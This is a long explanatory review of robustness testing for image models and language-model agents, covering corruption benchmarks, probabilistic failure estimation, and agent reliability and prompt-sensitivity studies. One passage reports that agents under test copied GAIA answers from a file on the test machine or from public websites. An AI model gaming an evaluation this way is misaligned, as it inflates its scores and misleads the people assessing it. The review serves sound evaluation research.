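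Among the models outside that baseline group, effective robustness to the re-collected ImageNet photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to small adversarial changes. Several models had become much more robust to artificial changes but gained little or nothing on new photographs. Training on far more data reduced the drop, but at best only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

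These correlations are low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on the new photographs was about 2 points. Some models did better on other natural shifts. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a model trained with artificial distortions had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. On neighbouring video frames, which differ slightly, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points, but their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that the standard models still classified more of the frames correctly.

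In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for driving. They tested networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or person. They compared the networks' scores under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the middle severity, with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

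| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' own figures for fog and night make it hard to accept their inference from the overall correlation that nobody needs to photograph real bad weather. Scores under artificial fog have a correlation of 0.35 with scores under real fog, and so account for about 12 per cent of the variation in them. Scores on images overlaid with pictures of ice crystals predicted real-fog scores much better, so the correlations probably reflect something besides resemblance to the weather. The obvious candidate is the models' general competence, because the study compares raw scores without subtracting what accuracy in clear weather would predict. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*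 (2025), a larger benchmark, repeats the comparison and the conclusion in nearly the same words, so it is hardly independent support.

Raw corruption scores may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, at least for snow. Good performance in artificial fog gives much less reason to expect that a model will work well in real fog.

### Where ordinary accuracy stops being a guide

Accuracy on normal data often predicts accuracy on shifted data better than any corruption test does. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on normal data against that on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes, a straight line explained 98 per cent of the variation for satellite images from later years and 99 per cent for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, but only 44 per cent for CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random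 noise.

The line was a very poor fit for a medical task, detecting tumour in patches of tissue from breast cancer patients. The shifted test set came from a hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that scored 95 per cent at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent at the new one. A buyer who saw only the original score could not have told which models would work at the new hospital.

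Later work suggests that a straight-line relationship between accuracy on normal and shifted data can still hide failures. A model can learn a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the X-rays of sicker patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of images that break the usual pattern. They found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models with higher normal accuracy did worse. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an account of this work from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, describes chest X-ray models that were among the best at one hospital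 and the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another, even though the average at the second hospital was still high.

The groups that Salaudeen and colleagues found made sense by content, which chance would not readily produce, although any search for reversals will turn up some by chance. There is also a known mechanism. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the relation between normal and shifted accuracy negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets leave out the shifts that would hurt models relying on a spurious correlation, so those models look fine.

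### Tests that need no labels

All these measurements require someone to supply the right answers. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between two outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, runs the model on both versions, and counts the pairs that break the relation. In an example from the ISO draft, adding a random web address to a social media post should leave the classifier's output unchanged. Other relations require the output to change, so if a tester mirrors a road photograph left to right, the detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. A manufacturer could run this check on thousands of hours of unlabelled footage. Researchers use paraphrases in a similar way to test language models.

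Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test of this kind alongside ImageNet-C. It counts how often a network's answer changes during short sequences in which an image shifts very slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. One defence against adversarial examples did well on this test even though attackers had already bypassed that defence.

A detector that never draws a box passes both the mirror test and a stability test. The tester can catch this failure by pasting a person into an empty lane and checking that the detector draws a new box. Without labels, though, the tester won't notice when the detector misses a real person in both the original and the mirrored photograph.

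### Neuron coverage

Testers also need a way to decide when they have tested enough. Programmers often measure what share of a program's code their tests have run, because a test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs. Neuron coverage, the equivalent for neural networks, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a set level. Wang and colleagues list it, along with coverage of the input domain, as a measure of whether a test set is adequate.

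The two-neuron network from the discussion of worst-case robustness shows the weakness of neuron coverage. The input 1 activates one neuron and the input −1 activates the other, so two tests reach full coverage. The network gives the right answer on both tests but the wrong answer for every pedestrian input above 1.5 or below −1.5, because the error depends on how strongly a neuron responds and not just on whether it does.

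In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images for real networks to raise neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers. High neuron coverage is therefore little reason to trust a test set.

### Combined conditions and matched pairs

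Coverage of the input domain counts conditions instead of neurons. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four types of road give 60 combinations, and the tester counts how many of them appear in the test set. The ISO draft requires testing each perturbation separately, where possible, and then testing meaningful combinations. Separate tests are not enough because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. A detector may work well in daytime fog and on clear evenings but miss almost every person in fog at dusk.

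Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a real case. They trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found:

- Overall it found 65 per cent of 24,650 people, and on clear days also 65 per cent.
- On rainy nights it found 58 per cent of 375.
- In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 out of 22.

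If the detector had missed all 22 people, the overall figure would have fallen by 0.02 of a percentage point. The sample is too small to show how bad the detector is in such fog. If the 22 results were independent, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent, and they may not be independent, since several of the people could be in the same photograph. But even 45 per cent is far below the result for clear days. The set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it.

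Researchers can create rare combinations of shifts artificially, but the results may not carry over to real ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares test sets with controlled shifts to test sets from real use. For one small network, pretraining on other data raised accuracy by about 19 points on the controlled sets and 8 on the real ones.

When a system scores badly in fog at dawn, the cause is also unclear. It could be the fog, the low light, or perhaps that people wear darker coats at that hour. The ISO draft describes isolating one cause with contrastive pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same person on the same street with and without fog. Real pairs are hard to get because other things in the scene change before the fog clears. Testers therefore usually add the fog by computer, so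 their results depend on how well artificial fog represents real fog.

Testers can instead compare photographs taken in clear weather with others taken in fog. The fog is real, but other things differ too. If the clear photographs come from city centres and the foggy ones from country roads, where people are fewer and farther away, part of the drop in performance is due to the change of location. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations also differ in the severity of the changes and in the measure reported, which makes their results hard to compare. Two manufacturers could both truthfully report a 5-point drop in fog when one had added light haze to photographs of city streets and the other had taken photographs in real fog on country roads.

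## The probability that a random input change causes an error

A drop in accuracy under noise is an average over many photographs, usually with one noisy copy of each, so it doesn't show how likely noise is to change the answer for any single photograph. For one photograph of a pedestrian, a tester can ask how often the detector would miss the person if the camera added new random noise each time.

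The tester first chooses a distribution of random changes to a photograph, such as adding a random amount between −8 and 8 brightness steps to each pixel value. The probability that a change drawn from this distribution causes an error is the local failure probability, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a measure of a network's robustness. Probabilistic robustness is one minus this probability. Both figures apply to one photograph and one distribution of changes, so neither gives the failure probability per demand.

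Definitions differ on whether the model's original answer must be right. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) counts a change as harmless if the answer stays the same, even if it was wrong, so its figure measures the stability of the model's answers.

### Chance and an opponent

A toy detector shows how much probabilistic and worst-case robustness can differ. It takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight. The weights are equal in size, but some are positive and some negative. The detector adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds a threshold.

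Random noise of up to eight steps per value mostly cancels out, because some changes raise the total while others lower it. With n values, the largest possible change in the total is √(3n) times the standard deviation of the random change, or 96 times for 3,072 values. If the total for one photograph exceeds the threshold by 4.75 standard deviations, about one noisy copy in a million falls below it, and the detector passes a test that allows one error in 100,000.

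An attacker who knows the weights can lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one, so the effects of the changes don't cancel. Changing each value by 0.4 of a step is enough to hide the pedestrian. The detector therefore fails a worst-case test that allows changes of up to eight steps, and would fail one that allowed only half a step.

The probability that a random change causes an error is the right measure when changes arise by chance, as sensor noise does. Rarity doesn't protect against someone searching for a harmful change, and Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may then matter more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between average and worst-case performance, since it requires correct answers for most changes. Using random noise in a method doesn't by itself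 make the result probabilistic in this sense. For example, Zhao classes randomized smoothing with the worst-case methods because it certifies a radius.

### How many samples plain sampling needs

The simplest way to estimate this probability is to draw N noisy copies of the input and count the errors. If the true failure probability is p, the expected count is Np and its standard deviation is about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 errors, which takes about 10⁸ copies when p is 10⁻⁶.

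Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run five million randomly altered copies of one small photograph through a network with two million parameters. At that rate, running 10⁸ copies would take 20 hours and would estimate the error probability for that photograph only.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for calculations of particle transmission, and structural engineers use a version called subset simulation. The method needs a score function, which measures how close each noisy copy of the input is to causing an error. For a classifier, this is usually the output for the strongest wrong class minus the output for the right class. The score is negative while the answer is right and reaches zero when the answer becomes wrong.

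1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies, score them, and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 1,000 is the first level.
2. Duplicate the kept copies at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. The acceptance rule also keeps the copies in line with the original noise distribution.
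4. Keep the top tenth again, set the next level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

For the toy detector, the score can be the distance from the threshold in standard deviations, which starts at −4.75.

| Level | Score at that level | Chance of reaching it from the previous level | Share of all noisy copies that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.47 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −2.42 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
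| 3 | −1.66 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −1.03 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.49 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 (error) | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

If the copies at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 7 per cent. But the saving at this probability is modest. Webb and colleagues used 1,000 small steps per copy at each level, which comes to about 50 million runs of the network, half as many as plain sampling needs. Going from a probability of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² roughly doubles the number of runs needed for splitting but multiplies the number for plain sampling by a million.

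The splitting method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172 and none for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

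### How splitting can miss a failure region

Splitting works well when the score rises gradually on the way to an error, but it can miss errors surrounded by low scores. Suppose a random change has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of causing an error that the score rises steadily towards, and a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing a speckle pattern that causes an error even though similar patterns score low. The first 10,000 copies include the speckle in about one run in a hundred. In the other runs, the method finds only the first kind of error and reports about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. Later copies can't reach the speckle, because the steps are small and the method rejects any that take the score below the current level. Most repeated runs would agree on this wrong estimate, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

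Breitung (2017) warned in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* that subset simulation relies on assumptions about the failure region that aren't immediately obvious. The *Subset sampling method* page in the documentation for OpenTURNS, a software library for such calculations, also notes counterexamples in which the estimate does not converge to the true probability.

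### Testing against a critical probability

A manufacturer may only need to know whether the failure probability is below some limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) treats this question as a hypothesis test. The tester sets a critical probability and declares the network locally robust only if the evidence rules out a higher failure probability with the chosen confidence.

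The procedure keeps as few as two noisy copies of the input. At each step it discards the copy with the lower score and replaces it with a new one that scores higher than the discarded one. The network fails the test if both copies reach the error region, and passes if they haven't done so within a set number of steps. That number is 167 for two copies, a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a 1 per cent limit on wrongly passing a network. Each step takes a few dozen runs of the network.

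The test used a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ on ImageNet photographs that ResNet50, a standard network, classified correctly. It passed 81 per cent of the photographs under noise of up to about five brightness steps and 59 per cent at about 15 steps. It needed fewer than 1,600 runs of the network per photograph on average.

The 1 per cent limit holds only if each replacement is a fair draw from everything above the current level, so it gives no protection against a missed region. On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the test passed all 107 cases that a formal verifier had proved, but also nine that the verifier had rejected, and it made the same decisions in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine to a critical probability that was still too high, at 10⁻⁵⁰. A missed region seems at least as likely, because with only five inputs, a cube that fills 10⁻⁵⁰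 of the input space has sides just one ten-billionth as long as each input's range.

ISO's draft standard on statistical methods adopts this kind of test. It requires the organisation to set the critical probability beforehand, based on the task and the context of use, but doesn't suggest a value.

### Training for random changes and for attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on 229 models. Their results for one network design, ResNet-18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 include these:

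| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 8 steps | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to about 31 steps | Correct under AutoAttack, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid, aimed at random changes | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

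Under mild noise, the probabilistic scores of the model trained on random noise and the one trained on adversarial examples differ by only half a percentage point, but an attacker can defeat the first on every image and the second on only about half. A high probabilistic score is therefore very poor evidence of resistance to attack.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness with no extra effort, and suggest there may be little practical need for training aimed at random changes. But their probabilistic scores cover only images that the model classified correctly before any change. Multiplying each score by the model's accuracy on unchanged images gives the share of all images that it classifies correctly both with and without noise. Under mild noise, that share is about 93 per cent for the noise-trained model and 84 per cent for the adversarially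 trained one, which reverses the ranking. Under the strongest noise, the adversarially trained model is ahead again, with 80 per cent against 66.

The benchmark also draws only 100 noisy copies per image. This is enough for a good average over thousands of images, but for a single image, correct answers on all 100 copies are compatible with a failure probability of up to about 3 per cent. None of these scores can show a failure probability anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁶.

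*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a newer training method that gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it raised ResNet-18's probabilistic robustness under the strongest noise from 46.9 to 59.8 per cent compared with standard adversarial training, but lowered accuracy under attack from 22.5 to 17.5 per cent. Compared with the best of the other adversarial methods, the gain in probabilistic robustness was only 0.3 to 3.5 points across two networks and two sets of images, and accuracy under attack was 7 to 15 points lower. On the larger network, however, the new method's accuracy on unchanged images was 7 to 8 points higher than that best method's, which may matter more in ordinary use.

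### Entropy and dropout as substitutes

Estimating a failure probability takes many runs, but the ISO draft also describes two signs of robustness that need fewer. One is the Shannon entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. An output of 99 per cent "pedestrian" and 1 per cent "no pedestrian" has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. According to the draft, low entropy across all predictions suggests higher robustness.

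Entropy can change while robustness stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives "pedestrian" a score of 1 and "no pedestrian" a score of 0, which the usual formula converts to confidences of 73 and 27 per cent. If a developer multiplies all the classifier's scores by ten, the entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.0007 bits. The top answer stays the same for every possible image, so every noisy copy and every attack has the same effect on it as before.

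The other sign comes from Monte Carlo dropout. The tester runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. The draft counts a model as robust if this variance is low and its predictions are relatively stable for most inputs. However, the procedure changes the network rather than the image, so it doesn't directly measure how changes to the image affect the output.

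Neither a wide spread nor high entropy reveals an error that the whole network has learned. If every pedestrian in the training photographs was upright, the network may have learned to treat anything lying flat as part of the road. It could then report "no pedestrian" with 99 per cent confidence when shown a person who has fallen. Switching off some neurons may change little, because the remaining ones learned from the same photographs, and adding noise may also change little. Either sign is still a useful warning, and a manufacturer could use it to pick out images for a person to check.

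### Choosing the distribution

A failure probability also depends on the noise distribution, including whether neighbouring pixels change together. In the toy detector's noise, each value changed independently. Suppose instead that image compression changes all 48 values in each block of four by four pixels by the same random amount. Each value still changes by up to eight steps, with the same distribution as before. If the weights within each block have the same sign, far less of the change cancels out, and the failure probability rises from one in a million to about one in four.

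Real networks show a milder version of this effect. In PRBench, the model trained on uniform noise scored 70.5 per cent under the largest uniform noise but 49.3 per cent under bell-curve noise of the same nominal size. The adversarially trained model's score fell by only about three points.

Ten of the 13 entries in Zhao's table of estimators use simple noise on the input values. Two use changes such as rotation, and one alters typed characters. Simple noise is easy to generate, but a manufacturer would need recordings from its own cameras to show that real disturbances resemble it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution of input changes is unknown. Someone still has to decide which changes to consider and justify leaving out others, such as water on the lens or a failing sensor.

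## How language models and agents respond to rewording, faults and repetition

Testers check a language model's robustness by changing its input in ways that they judge to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing it, adding typing errors or altering the layout. They rely on judgement because text can't be altered by a set number of brightness steps, as an image can, and changing one word can leave a request as it was ("start" for "begin") or reverse it ("never" for "always"). Real users' inputs often vary in the same ways. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites an estimate that about 14 per cent of health searches contain typos.

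An agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to complete a task step by step, for example by searching the web, querying a database or issuing a refund. The tools' responses can also vary. A database may return the same fields in a different order or under different names, and a web service may time out.

The same request can also produce different results on different runs. Most models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero the output can vary, because the provider's computers process requests in batches of varying size, and the rounding errors change with the batch size.

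### Twelve measures on fifteen models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured all these kinds of variation on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

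Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested it with five paraphrases of each instruction, altered data formats, and a 20 per cent chance of a fault on each tool call. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and checked the records for broken rules. All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

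| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
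| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, among tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a task the agent completed has a higher confidence than one it failed |
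| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where success is 1 and failure 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

### Consistent failure

The formula for outcome consistency is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A success rate of 0.9 therefore scores 0.64, and a rate of 0.5 scores 0. A rate of 0 scores 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Agents that usually fail can also score highly in practice. In the results table of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers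 maintain, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7 per cent of its tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy because agents with the same accuracy may need to be handled differently. For example, one agent might always complete the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fail the other 40. Its consistency is 1, and an operator can identify those 40 tasks and give them to a person. Another agent might succeed on every task three times in five. Its accuracy is also 60 per cent, but its consistency is 0.04, so no task is safe to leave to it. The researchers acknowledge that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but current agents are far from perfectly accurate.

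A measure called pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, also distinguishes these agents. With five runs, it is 0.60 for the agent with fixed failures, 0.08 for the erratic one and 0 for an agent that always fails. Pan and colleagues include all-of-k reporting in their reliability programme. Pass^k seems the better measure for deciding whether to rely on an agent, because consistent failure does not raise it.

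Five runs are also very few. An agent whose true success rate is one half should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because some tasks succeed or fail on nearly every run by chance. If an agent fails a task on one run in 20, five runs will show no failure 77 per cent of the time. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) repeated each of 186 training experiments 100 times and found that models with good average performance could have long tails of very bad results, which the usual three to ten repetitions may miss.

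### What the robustness ratio leaves out

The robustness ratio does not show how well a system performed to begin with, and neither do the drops in accuracy that testers report for fog. An agent that completes 50 per cent of its tasks both with and without paraphrases scores 1.0, while one that falls from 90 to 81 per cent with paraphrases scores 0.9.

The ratio also compares totals, so gains and losses cancel. If a paraphrase turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the score is still 1. In Princeton University's table, the agent with the highest prompt robustness (0.96) has the lowest outcome consistency (0.55). Its average result hardly changes when testers reword the tasks, but its result on a given task often changes when they run it again with the same wording.

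### Confidence that is right on average

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose two agents each complete 70 per cent of their tasks. Agent A reports 70 per cent confidence on every task, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Agent B reports 95 per cent on the tasks it completes and 30 per cent on those it fails. Its calibration is only 0.875, but its discrimination is perfect, and a person who checks every result with confidence below 50 per cent will catch every failure. The Brier score, scaled here so that 1 is perfect, reflects both properties and is 0.79 for A and 0.97 for B.

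### The overall score, and safety outside it

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score averages the scores for outcome, actions and resources, the robustness score is the mean of the three ratios, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. An agent can fail most of its tasks and still get a seemingly respectable reliability score. In Princeton University's table, the agent that completes 16.7 per cent of its tasks scores 0.69 overall, while the most accurate agent, which completes 80 per cent, scores 0.85.

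Rabanser and colleagues call this number reliability, but they acknowledge that it isn't the probability that a system performs its intended function. They explain that nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent, how often it will receive each kind of request, or under what conditions it will operate. They offer the measures as a practical start while that work continues.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that does the worst possible harm on 1 task in 100 therefore scores 0.99. If safety were averaged equally with the other three groups, this agent's total would be only 0.0025 lower than that of an otherwise identical agent that does no harm. The researchers therefore leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a separate limit on use. This solves only part of the problem because the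 safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on 4 tasks in 100 also scores 0.99.

Merging the other scores is also debatable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps them separate and sets a minimum for each.

### Better accuracy, slightly better reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show whether the newest models follow the same pattern.

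Most models had low outcome consistency. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's table has a discrimination of 0.54, while random guessing would give 0.5. Having a person check that agent's least confident results would catch only slightly more errors than checking results at random.

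Agents coped well with faults and altered formats, and 12 of the 15 kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy under faults. The models differed more in how they handled paraphrases, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but rewording badly.

The fault test is mild, which may explain much of the contrast. The testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, and these retries succeed 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. All three fail 10.5 per cent of the time, so when 20 per cent of calls have faults, the agent has to handle a fault on only about 2 per cent of calls. Nine in ten of those faults are plain error messages, such as a timeout. About 1 call in 500 returns incomplete, garbled or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer.

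Not all the paraphrases are as hard as the originals. In one GAIA example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent can skip two reasoning steps.

Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Most violations were rated low or medium in severity, but this result depends partly on the scale. The researchers told GPT-4o to rate exposure of personal data as high, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but then counted scores from 5.5 to 8 as medium and gave them half the maximum weight.

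Rabanser and colleagues list other limits of their study. They tested two sets of tasks, with one design of surrounding software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or combine them differently. They also set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

The researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites, and blocked access to both for the final version. Copying answers inflates measured consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will give the same one each time testers repeat or reword the question.

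### Whether sensitivity to wording is a fault of the test

Many studies have found that rewording a question changes a model's score a great deal. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this change comes from how testers score the answers. On multiple-choice questions, testers often count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what it writes. On open questions, a program may check for exact wording. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in another form.

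Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates for the questions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates under the usual rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the answers matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models became steadier too, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the ranking was about equally steady under both methods. This is good evidence that the large swings come from poor scoring rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

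To check the judge, people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues take the high agreement as further support, but the grades are also evidence against their conclusion. On 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48 per cent. Average accuracy can stay level despite these changes because they cancel out.

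Both sides can therefore be right. Rewording has little effect on a modern model's average score on an accurately marked test, but it fairly often changes whether the model answers a particular question correctly. The average matters to someone choosing between models, but a patient with one question needs a correct answer to it. Some of the 27 per cent may be run-to-run variation unrelated to wording, which testers could measure by repeating each template unchanged.

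Other researchers have looked for a cause of prompt sensitivity inside the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's output score into contributions from combinations of input words and measured how these contributions changed under slight rewording. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned on examples of good answers, in models that use all their weights for every word, and when the prompt included worked examples. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains the sensitivity by treating the model as a mathematical function and approximating how its output changes near a given prompt. Errors in matching answers can't explain changes inside the model, but these internal changes don't always alter the final answer.

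*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a study of older models, includes a case in which one rewording led to a formatting error and another to a wrong diagnosis. The model had to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and breathlessness, and return the result in a field named "answer". When the vocabulary changed, it still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but under a different field name. When the sentence order changed, it wrongly diagnosed fluid in the lungs. A human reader would overlook the wrong field name, but hospital software that reads the "answer" field to update a record may miss the diagnosis, so a scoring artefact in a test can be a real failure in an automated system.

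The dispute also bears on the agent results. GAIA counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text, apart from small differences in format, whereas τ-bench checks the final state of the database. Paraphrasing reduced performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to GAIA's open-ended tasks, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search. Strict matching may also contribute, and having people regrade the GAIA answers would show how much.

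### Medical advice under changed wording

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. For each case, the model or physician decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers changed the patient's gender, removed signs of it, or rewrote the account in a more colourful or more anxious tone. They asked each model three times and used its majority answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

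GPT-4o was right on 91.7 per cent of the original cases and the physicians on 90.5 per cent. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and that of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, by 16. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never fell by more than 3.6 points, but it was the lowest on the original cases. Most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse.

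Rewording a case can accidentally change its medical facts, so a different answer may be correct. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers chose cases on which the physicians' majority view was stable. All five models are at least a generation old.

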